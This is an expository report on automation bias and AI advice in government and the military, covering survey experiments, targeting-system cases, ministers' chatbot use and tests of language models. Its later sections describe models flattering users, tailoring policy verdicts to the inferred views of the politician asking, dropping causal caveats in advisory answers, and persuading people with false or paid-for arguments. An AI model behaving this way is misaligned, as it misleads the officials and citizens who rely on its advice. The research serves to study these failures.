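People who understand AI should be better at recognising when it is wrong, but those who know only a little may overrate both the AI and their own understanding. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for this pattern in a national security task. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should.

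### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They started with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see every feature clearly.

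In most test rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing and training. They decided at random whether the advice would be right, regardless of the description.

Participants changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, about half of it would have agreed with their first answer. If they rarely changed an answer that the advice agreed with, they changed nearly half of the answers that it disagreed with.

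### What knowledge of AI changes

Horowitz and Kahn measured each participant's familiarity with AI (for example, from the news or friends), experience (programming and using AI applications) and knowledge (two quiz questions). They combined the three into an index of AI background. The table shows how likely people were to change an answer after advice from the AI, with their other characteristics held constant:

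| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The likelihood rises and then falls on every measure, as the researchers had predicted. They interpret the low starting point as slight algorithm aversion, the peak as automation bias and the later fall as a more balanced use of AI.

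The fall is less certain than the rise. The 16% figure for the combined index appears to be a prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. The published coefficients imply about 19% at 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics. If so, the people with the strongest AI background changed their answers about as often as those with none, and people in between did so about five percentage points more often.

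A changed answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because participants on average could hardly tell the aircraft apart. They got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. The curve therefore shows who changed their answers most readily, but not who was biased.

Another analysis gives better evidence that knowing about AI helps. It covers cases where people who did badly in practice switched from a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse, after AI advice. Among those with the weakest AI background, about half of these switches were improvements, roughly what blind switching would produce. The share rose to nearly 70% among those with the strongest background.

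The index measures exposure to AI more than understanding of it. The quiz counts for only a fifth of the score because it was so hard that just 25 people answered both questions fully correctly. A minister who follows AI news and uses several AI applications could score fairly high without knowing what kinds of mistakes a chatbot makes.

Other conditions had effects of a similar size. People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the researchers had described the AI as thoroughly tested. That description mainly affected people who already trusted AI more than average. Doing well in the practice rounds made people less willing to switch. Those who got every round right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

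People changed their answers most often when advised by a human analyst described as fully trained. When the adviser was described as still in training, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished AI to an analyst who is prone to human error.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets there with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were taking a compulsory international relations course and received a tiny amount of credit for completing the survey.

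| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was fully tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates of switching, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not explain why they are higher. By either set of figures, the cadets switched much less often than the public. Neither group responded very differently to human and AI advisers. But the cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as tested as when it was described as untested, while this description made almost no difference to the public sample.

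The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex. Cadets followed wrong advice on only 20 occasions in these rounds, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

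The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more open to good advice. The figures do not support this conclusion well. The analysis covers 516 rounds, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The true rate of under-reliance could be much lower and could differ between the groups.

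The researchers think training may explain the cadets' better performance. West Point teaches all cadets about AI and about making decisions with serious consequences. The cadets knew much more about AI than the public sample, and 14% answered both quiz questions correctly. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but less convinced of its accuracy. Among the public, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

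However, knowledge of AI may not have made the difference. Once the researchers accounted for whether someone was a cadet, neither AI background nor success during practice predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may have protected them, such as military training or the qualities that got them into West Point. They were also all at an American academy and took part three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had become widely known. Researchers would have to give a course on AI to some cadets at random to isolate its effect. Twenty hours of AI training did not prevent automation bias among doctors in Pakistan, so a ministry should test such a course before relying on it.

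### Approving force on an AI's analysis

Most of the cadets will not make decisions about war and peace for decades, if ever. *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with US national security experts, who were less likely to support military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

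AI did not make them more cautious in every respect. They thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed American troops than when the accident involved only human operators. An official who distrusts her own side's AI may therefore hesitate to use force, but respond more harshly when an enemy's AI causes an accident.

Soldiers in Israel showed similar distrust. In a study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral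 damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to a targeting system because it is a machine. But like the Dutch experiments with the three teachers, it does not show whether soldiers defer too much to human and AI sources alike.

People may also ignore AI advice because they trust what they can see for themselves. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations in which AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could perceive directly. A minister can seldom observe a problem directly. She learns about passenger numbers or an enemy's troop movements from reports, which an AI may have summarized for her.

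*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These officers are closer to senior officials, since the colleges educate many of the military's future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology, and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko varied details such as the AI's precision, how much control humans kept, and how many civilians died, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

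Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans shared control with the AI and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. In the scenarios with the most civilian deaths, it fell to 0.47. Officers also trusted AI more when it was subject to international regulation than when it was not, and one wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

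Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers have sensible criteria for trusting AI, but not that they apply those criteria under pressure. The scenarios included the AI's precision and the number of deaths, which an officer would have to find out or estimate before a real decision. They also described a military technology in use, which officers may trust more or less than an AI that recommends whether to go to war.

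### When AI takes charge

Christopher Whyte, who teaches at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, studied how professionals react when AI appears in a sudden crisis. In one study, almost 700 emergency-management and homeland-security professionals from four countries responded to simulated attacks. According to the school, participants were more hesitant and doubted their abilities more when an AI conducted the whole attack than when the attackers were human hackers, with or without help from AI.

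AI was the opponent in these attacks, so the professionals' hesitation is weak evidence of how they would treat an AI adviser. Two other simulations, with military and policy professionals, are more relevant because they compared crises without AI, with AI as decision support, and with AI that had authority to make decisions. The VCU Wilder School reports that when AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it only supported their decisions, they behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis.

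An AI policy adviser is a form of decision support, so it may not trigger the caution people feel when a machine takes control. Even if officials treat its advice as critically as a colleague's, it may make mistakes that a colleague wouldn't, and their usual checks may miss them. Caution also has limits, since an official can ask for three more reports and then follow the AI's advice anyway.

People's beliefs about AI also seem to matter. *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) describes a simulation with national security decision-makers from across the United States. They became wary and less assertive when they saw AI shaping events, and their level of training affected this response. But the wariness disappeared among those who thought AI could fully replace them in their work, and education did much less to steer them towards prudent decisions. Training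 could therefore do the least for ministry officials who already believe AI can do their job, even though they need it most.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects leaders in a crisis to be reluctant to let an AI make the final decision. It suggests they could still use one to criticize their preferred strategy or to check that they had considered the main alternatives. This could improve their decisions only if they took the criticism seriously, and a leader who has already made up her mind may ask for objections and then dismiss them.

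### The school in Minab

It can be hard to establish whether officials relied too much on AI. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes how Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir denies that there is evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

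Outdated intelligence could have misled a human analyst just as easily as an AI. If officers dismissed a warning because they trusted the system, they showed automation bias, but if they had no time to read it, the pace of the operation was a more important cause. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know what the system recommended, who saw the warnings, and how long those people had to act on them.

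During the war, the American admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). In an earlier demonstration, Maven allowed a team of 20 to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. Such a reduction leaves fewer people to notice that a file is out of date.

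Commanders may also decide in advance how much error to accept. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected fighters in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to approve each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* says those reports are probably wrong and attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence level its commanders had chosen to accept. An operator who applies such a rule is not necessarily biased, because the organisation has already decided how far to defer to the system, as with the Patriot crews' default settings.

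Shereshevsky raises a different concern that would remain even if every recommendation were correct. Human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI could identify 50 in a day. Armies don't have to attack every lawful target, and in the past they often lacked the capacity to do so. AI could remove that limit and lead to far more destruction without any unlawful strike. This argument is theoretical, and it could apply to civilian policy too. A finance minister whose AI adviser finds 50 defensible spending cuts a day may cut more than she would have if her staff had found 10 in a year.

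### How close these people are to ministers

The most senior participants in this research did the tasks that reveal the least about automation bias. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey whose respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. These respondents closely resemble the officials who advise presidents, but they gave opinions about AI and did not have to decide whether to follow its advice. Lushenko's war college officers rated their trust in hypothetical AI systems. Only the cadets and the public received advice that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

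Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public, which is a weak basis for predictions about ministers because ministers rarely have to classify a picture in ten seconds. They had good reasons for surveying the public, however. They point out that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior military personnel rather than "elites working in the White House", and that the public's views are often a good guide to those of elites.

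The military also has more control over how its people use AI than a ministry has over its minister. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that armed forces may be unusually well placed to manage the risks because they can test systems, set rules for their use and train users rigorously. Career officials could receive similar training, but a new minister may start asking a chatbot for advice on her first day, and nobody in her department can require her to complete training first.

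Self-confidence could also have different effects at the top of government. In the aircraft experiment, people who had done well in practice were less willing to change their answers, and they had some reason to trust themselves because they had just seen their results. A minister may be equally confident after a successful career without ever learning how accurate her policy forecasts were. She might then reject good advice from an AI, or accept bad advice that agrees with her.

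War colleges and civil service schools could test senior officers and officials more directly by giving them a realistic policy problem, a flawed recommendation labelled as coming from an AI or a human, and a file containing evidence of the flaw. Researchers could then see who opened the file and who changed their decision after reading it.

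## Ministers' chatbots and briefings that change with the reader

Ministers rarely take part in experiments, but a few have described how they use chatbots. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts. He gives it his unsorted ideas, asks it to put them in order and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and then repeats the process, usually four or five times.

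AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies how algorithms affect society, requested the chatbot prompts the minister had written in office. The digital ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, Marsh (2026) doubts that so much thinking with a chatbot could be separate from a minister's job.

In June 2026 the ministry gave a different account, after *Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung* (Schach, 2026) reported that AI apparently wrote large parts of several of Wildberger's speeches and newspaper articles. According to Kurier's *Deutscher Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Reden und Gastbeiträge von KI schreiben* (2026), this finding relied on detection software, which can't prove that AI wrote a text. But a ministry spokesman confirmed that Wildberger uses AI as a working tool and that it had helped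 with these texts. He said the human remains responsible and has to check, change and decide. ntv's *Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Texte von KI schreiben* (2026) reports that the articles had appeared without any notice that AI was involved.

None of this proves that Wildberger defers too much. A minister who sends a chatbot's answer back four or five times may be checking it more carefully than he would check a memo. But each round also builds on ideas the chatbot added in the previous round, so by the end he may not know which ideas were his own.

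Other ministers have revealed less. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggestions astonishing, even down to the wording, but he did not name the tool. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts that Peter Kyle had given ChatGPT as technology secretary. He had asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The last question comes closest to policy advice, because different answers, such as a lack of skills or cost, would suggest different policies. The government later refused requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

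Civil servants' use is easier to count. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its officials, could summarise documents and present information as a note for the cabinet. In summer 2025 its more than 6,000 users sent about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments had free access to Microsoft's Copilot. The figures do not show how often users asked for a recommendation, or what they did with the answers.

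Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid using them to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the media. Such a rule is hard to enforce fully, because an official could ask a chatbot to explain the issue and then write the answer herself. The chatbot's explanation might still determine what she considers important.

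### The American tariffs of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot supposedly shaping policy has some of the weakest evidence. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs meant to punish countries for unfair trade imbalances, with high rates for some very poor countries that buy few American goods. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the rates, then noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits.

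Marsh thinks officials seem to have taken the formula from a chatbot, but concedes that nobody can prove it. The formula was so simple that officials could have come up with it themselves. Without their chat records, the match between their formula and the chatbot's is suggestive at most.

If officials did copy the formula, they made an unusually clear commission error. The chatbots had warned that it was simplistic and carried many risks, so the same answer would have contained both the advice and the evidence against it.

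### Two offices, two answers

Since governments release few real prompts, AlgorithmWatch wrote the kind that officials might use and varied details such as the minister's name. One prompt came from an imaginary policy analyst preparing for a hearing of the German parliament's digital committee. Two politicians' offices had emailed her for help, and the model had to draft a reply to each.

The office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, supported strong regulation of AI and feared that without it the dominant companies would entrench their power. The office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, feared that sweeping regulation would favour firms that can afford lawyers and compliance departments. Both offices wrote that they wanted to be evidence-based and acknowledge uncertainties, and asked what the evidence most strongly supported.

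The model rated the case for strong regulation as better supported when answering Esken's office, and the case for caution as better supported when answering Merz's. It labelled both answers "Medium confidence". If that means a probability above 50%, the answers cannot both be justified, because opposing positions cannot each be more likely than not.

This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to the views it infers the user holds. Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the test does not isolate that cause, because the two emails also expressed opposite worries and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The distinction matters less in practice, since a real request from a minister's office will often reveal her name, party and worries together. Some official guidance even encourages staff to tell the chatbot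 whom a briefing is for.

### The same argument from another source

Another test changed only the name of the organisation behind an argument. The model rated, from 0 to 1, the strength of the argument that climate science demands every available zero-carbon technology, including nuclear power. The rating was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to KOF, an economics institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it named the Swiss Energy Foundation, which has long opposed nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that such a stance was highly implausible for the foundation and that this severely undermined the argument's credibility.

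Many people would conclude the opposite and find an argument for nuclear power more impressive if it had convinced an opponent. Marsh therefore worries that officials will not expect this effect, which AlgorithmWatch calls "coherence bias".

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) gives more detail about these rating tests. Michele Loi did 26 runs for AlgorithmWatch's project on two models that are now old, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In most runs, the model rated the same text about seven times in one conversation, each time with a different source, so earlier ratings may have affected later ones. The ratings did not change in eight runs. In another, the rating of an argument for relaxing Germany's limit on public debt rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for opposing debt. The model treated his apparent change of mind as a sign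 that the argument was strong, which is how many people would have reacted to the Swiss example.

Marsh also stresses that similar changes to other prompts sometimes made no difference, and the chatbot sometimes pointed out that the user wanted support for a particular view. The tests show that such shifts happen, but not how often officials encounter them.

Loi later ran a larger study with 2,976 ratings, each from a separate request, which removes the influence of earlier ratings. It included newer models. The table gives average ratings by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol of two arguments about American AI policy, attributed either to the anti-war group CODEPINK or to the College Republicans:

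| | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National-security argument | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The source mattered a great deal for one argument and hardly at all for the other. If the model simply preferred one group, that group would have scored higher on both arguments by a similar amount. Two Claude models also showed effects of this kind in German and Swiss debates, while GPT-4o showed only small ones, so newer models are not necessarily less sensitive to the source.

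The effect of nationality can be even larger. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked models how far they agreed with political statements. In an example Loi quotes, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position.

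Loi accepts that models can take sources into account. When an official can't check a claim herself, it helps to know who made it and what they sacrificed by making it. The model may also have had good reason to find the Swiss attribution odd, since the researchers had supplied it for the test. But the quality of the argument doesn't depend on whether the foundation really made it. The model would have served an official better by warning that the quotation looked doubtful and leaving its rating of the argument unchanged.

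### Why fact-checking does not catch this

A fact-checker might find nothing wrong with either reply about AI regulation. Compliance costs can hurt small firms, and weak rules can help dominant ones, so both replies could be entirely true. The replies differ in how much weight they give each consideration, which an official can't look up.

She also sees only one version of the answer. Esken's staff would have to ask the same question on Merz's behalf to discover that the answer depends on the reader. Marsh supports proposals that officials try several prompts for each task, which could reveal such a reversal, but only if they vary the point of view as well as the wording. A minister who has already said that she wants to close the railway line may ask five differently worded questions and get five arguments for closing it.

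Sycophancy makes selective adherence harder to detect. In the Dutch experiments with the three teachers, the researchers fixed the advice beforehand, and participants could accept or reject it. A chatbot can adjust its advice to the minister's views. If it infers from her question that she thinks rural railways waste money, it may give her a well-argued case for closing them, which she then accepts because it fits what she believes. An adviser who didn't know her views would sometimes disagree with her, giving her a reason to reconsider.

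The usual measures of reliance would also fail to detect the problem. A minister whose chatbot always agrees with her never abandons a correct judgment because of wrong advice, so she would appear to judge independently even if every answer made her more certain of a mistaken view.

Marsh points out that officials who phrase their questions in similar ways will tend to get similar answers, and may mistake this for a consensus. Across a whole government, chatbots could therefore make colleagues in one ministry think more alike while making opposing parties more confident in their disagreements. Nobody has yet measured either effect among officials using chatbots in their daily work, and the second would be hard to separate from ordinary party politics.

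### Findings that contradict intuition

Chatbots can also be wrong about policy for reasons unrelated to the reader. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested four models on 40 real policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had already measured. Some of those effects were counter-intuitive. For example, when daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because the fine turned a moral duty into a service they could buy.

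In 26 of the cases, the model had to say whether something had increased, decreased or not changed significantly. Guessing would produce about a third of the right answers. The table shows how accuracy on these cases varied with the prompt, averaged across the four models:

| Prompt | All 26 cases | Eight counter-intuitive cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 72% | 70% |
| Request to think step by step | 93% | 84% |
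| "Experienced econometrician" role | 53% | 65% |
| False claim that analysts agree the policy had no effect | 34% | 42% |

The paper's main finding is that thinking step by step helped models less with counter-intuitive results than with obvious ones. This suggests that models start from an intuitive answer and don't fully escape it. Averaged over all the prompts, though, they did about as well on counter-intuitive cases (69% correct) as on obvious ones (68%).

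The last two rows matter more for officials. Advice on writing prompts often suggests giving the chatbot a role, such as an experienced policy researcher, but doing so in this test made the answers worse. The false consensus harmed the answers most. An official could easily introduce one by accident, for instance by pasting in a memo that says analysts agree that earlier railway closures did not affect employment. The chatbot might then repeat the claim, and the official might take this as independent confirmation. Asking the same question again would not help much. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the eight counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 72%, because the models kept making the same mistakes.

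The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counter-intuitive answers right, and GPT-4.1 only 43%. GPT-5.2's score covers 26 cases across all five prompts in the study, so even if all its errors came when it was given the false consensus, it resisted that consensus at least 70% of the time. More capable models have come out since. But all 40 cases came from published research that the models had probably seen in training, whereas a minister usually asks about a policy that nobody has tried yet.

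### Claims about cause and effect

The AI in the first railway example treated a fall in passengers as a reason for closure and overlooked the repairs that had shut the line. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether models warn users about such alternative explanations.

The study used six business scenarios in which the evidence did not establish a cause. In one, a firm's staff spent 40% less time writing reports after the firm adopted AI, but it had improved its working methods at the same time. Four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, received each scenario in two forms, one with a request for an academic examination of the causal relationship and the other with a request for advice a manager could present at a meeting.

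In the academic form, 92% to 100% of each model's answers named a specific reason for doubt, such as another change that could explain the result. In the advisory form, only 7% to 18% did. Nearly all of the advisory answers that gave such a reason came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to introduce AI. Only one of the 200 answers to users who had asked for a concrete recommendation, or for help justifying one, contained such a warning.

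The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the academic prompt told the models to think about causal relationships. The scenarios also concerned companies rather than governments. Still, a minister's office is likely to make the kind of request that led the models to leave out the warnings. An official who asks how to present the case for closing the line may never hear about the repairs, whereas one who asks how to judge the fall in passengers is more likely to.

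The models could give the warnings when prompted. After the researcher asked them in a one-sentence follow-up to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, the share of answers that named a reason for doubt rose to between 73% and 100%. An official who already suspects the problem can therefore fix it easily, but one with automation bias is less likely to ask, since she sees nothing in the first answer that needs correcting.

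### Leanings in foreign policy

Foreign policy questions often have no correct answer, but researchers can check whether a model treats countries differently. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a test with 400 scenarios written by international relations scholars. The paper appears to date from early 2025, so the models it covers are several generations old.

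Some models recommended escalating a crisis much more readily than others. All of them recommended escalation more often for the United States, Britain and France than for Russia or China. They also strongly tended to recommend cooperation, especially in advice about American and British foreign policy.

Advice can reasonably differ between countries, because their alliances and military strength differ. But a British foreign secretary who asks a chatbot about a crisis cannot tell from the answer whether it would have recommended restraint to her Chinese counterpart. Her ministry may also get more aggressive advice if it replaces one chatbot with another to save money, even if nobody has chosen a more aggressive policy.

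### Do people notice when a chatbot is wrong?

Errors and leanings would do less damage if users learned to discount an unreliable chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

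The researchers had instructed the assistant, a language model, to argue for a particular answer, using false information if necessary. It was right about the first four questions for some participants and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth question it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table shows how many participants the assistant persuaded on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, participants had been very unsure about this question. In the third, it was the question they had been most confident about and had answered correctly, so the assistant was always wrong.

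| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure, learned the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, did not learn them | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers became more wary of an assistant that had misled them. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance, but in either case a large share of people gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of.

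Participants had some ability to recognize false arguments. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers that the assistant argued for against their own view, and 48% of the false ones. But even those who had resisted a false claim did not seem to trust the assistant less afterwards. They apparently judged each argument separately, without keeping track of how often the assistant had been wrong.

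Most ministers and officials are like the participants who received no feedback, because the results of policy advice are slow to appear and hard to interpret. In the experiment, participants' reliance on the assistant fell only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. They relied on it heavily from the first conversation, which suggests that a new minister could defer to a chatbot in her first week.

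Conversation made the assistant more persuasive. In the third experiment, the assistant changed the final answers of 42% of participants who had a conversation with it, compared with 17% of those who saw only a short message stating its answer. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the court studies, in which judges saw only a score, to chatbots. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. A chatbot that praises a minister's instincts may therefore be more likely to change her mind about the details.

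In the fourth experiment, people followed a language model in 83% of conversations and a human adviser in 65%. The human advisers were other participants without special knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot would persuade a minister more than her chief economist would. All four experiments used students or online participants and non-political questions. Companies also don't normally instruct their chatbots to mislead users. The results are best read as evidence of what people fail to notice when a fluent adviser happens to be wrong.

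### When the adviser has an interest

A chatbot may also have instructions to promote something. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked online participants to choose between two investment funds that tracked the same index. One charged more for each purchase and the other took a larger share of the final value. The amount a participant invested determined which fund would leave her with more money, whatever the market did, but this was hard to see.

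Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had instructions to promote one fund chosen at random. Compared with people without advice, these participants were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 29.3 points less likely when it promoted the worse one. On these figures, such a chatbot would need to promote the better fund more than 55% of the time to do more good than harm.

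The chatbot was just as influential when participants were told that it came from a bank that would profit if they took its advice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but less. The share of good choices was 9.9 points higher with the bank's chatbot than with these advisers when they promoted the better fund, and 13.6 points lower when they promoted the worse one. People who said they worked as financial advisers were more influential than other human advisers, but less influential than the chatbot.

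This question had a provably correct answer, which participants could have worked out from the fees. Most policy questions have no such answer, but ministries face some that do, such as which of two suppliers is cheaper over ten years. The experiment suggests that disclosing who made the chatbot and what they stand to gain would not be enough to protect an official who relies on it for such a comparison.

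### Advice from staff who expect a chatbot

The experiment closest to public administration involved forecasts rather than arguments. In *City Manager Game*, part of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 online participants made forecasts about municipal tasks, received numerical advice and then gave a final figure. In some rounds the advice came from two AI sources, one presented as their organisation's system and the other as their personal assistant. In those rounds, they gave only about a third of the weight to their own first estimate and about two-thirds to the two AI sources combined.

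If a ministry's official system and the minister's own chatbot run on the same model, the minister may give two-thirds of the weight to what is really one opinion. The study's participants were not officials, and the advice they received was a number without any argument, so the size of the effect could differ in a real ministry.

The paper also considers how other advisers should respond. Suppose a ministry's analysts expect 100,000 passengers a year on the railway line but know that the minister's chatbot will predict 120,000. If they think she will average the two figures, they could tell her 80,000 so that she arrives at 100,000. In the game, adjusting the advice in this way reduced the average error but did not eliminate it, partly because participants also gave weight to their own first estimates.

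This habit would be dangerous in a ministry, because if the minister did not consult her chatbot that day, she would be left with a forecast that her own analysts knew was too low. In the paper's mathematical model, the difficulty comes from not knowing whether she has consulted it. Advisers who know that she always does, or never does, can allow for it. A minister who tells her staff what she asked a chatbot and what it answered gives them a better option, because they can explain directly why they think the 120,000 is wrong.

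## Legislators and AI-drafted bills

Legislators often vote on text that somebody else wrote, so AI advice can reach them even if they have never used a chatbot. It may come in a colleague's bill, a researcher's summary or a list of questions for a hearing. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, cites preliminary 2026 data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a global organisation of national parliaments, in which 88% of parliaments reported using AI.

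Much of this use has little to do with policy advice. Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?* examines 72 uses of AI that eight countries and the European Union had reported to the IPU by July 2025, including tools for public engagement and cybersecurity. A parliament that uses AI only to transcribe its debates would presumably count towards the 88%.

Official figures also miss the AI tools that members and staff use without permission. A report on a 2026 meeting in Rome of senior officials from 23 parliaments called this "shadow AI" and treated it as a sign that the official tools do not meet users' needs. *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the European Parliament was about to launch its own platform, with secure access to ChatGPT, Claude and several other models. Secure access protects confidential documents, but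 it does not make the models' answers more accurate.

Chile's Chamber of Deputies has a stricter policy. According to Rey, every institutional document must carry a colour-coded declaration of how much AI was involved, and nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source, regardless of its quality.

### Members who avoid AI and staff who use it

*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of the US Congress and state governors said they had never or rarely used AI. When the reporters asked Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, he answered "Heavens no". By contrast, Senator John Hickenlooper said he used it for everything and could not believe that any senator did not.

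Members who avoid AI can still receive its advice through their staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes the office of Cleo Fields, a Louisiana congressman who does not use AI. His press secretary saves three or four hours a week with Claude. She uses it to find reporters' contact details, but not to write anything in his name.

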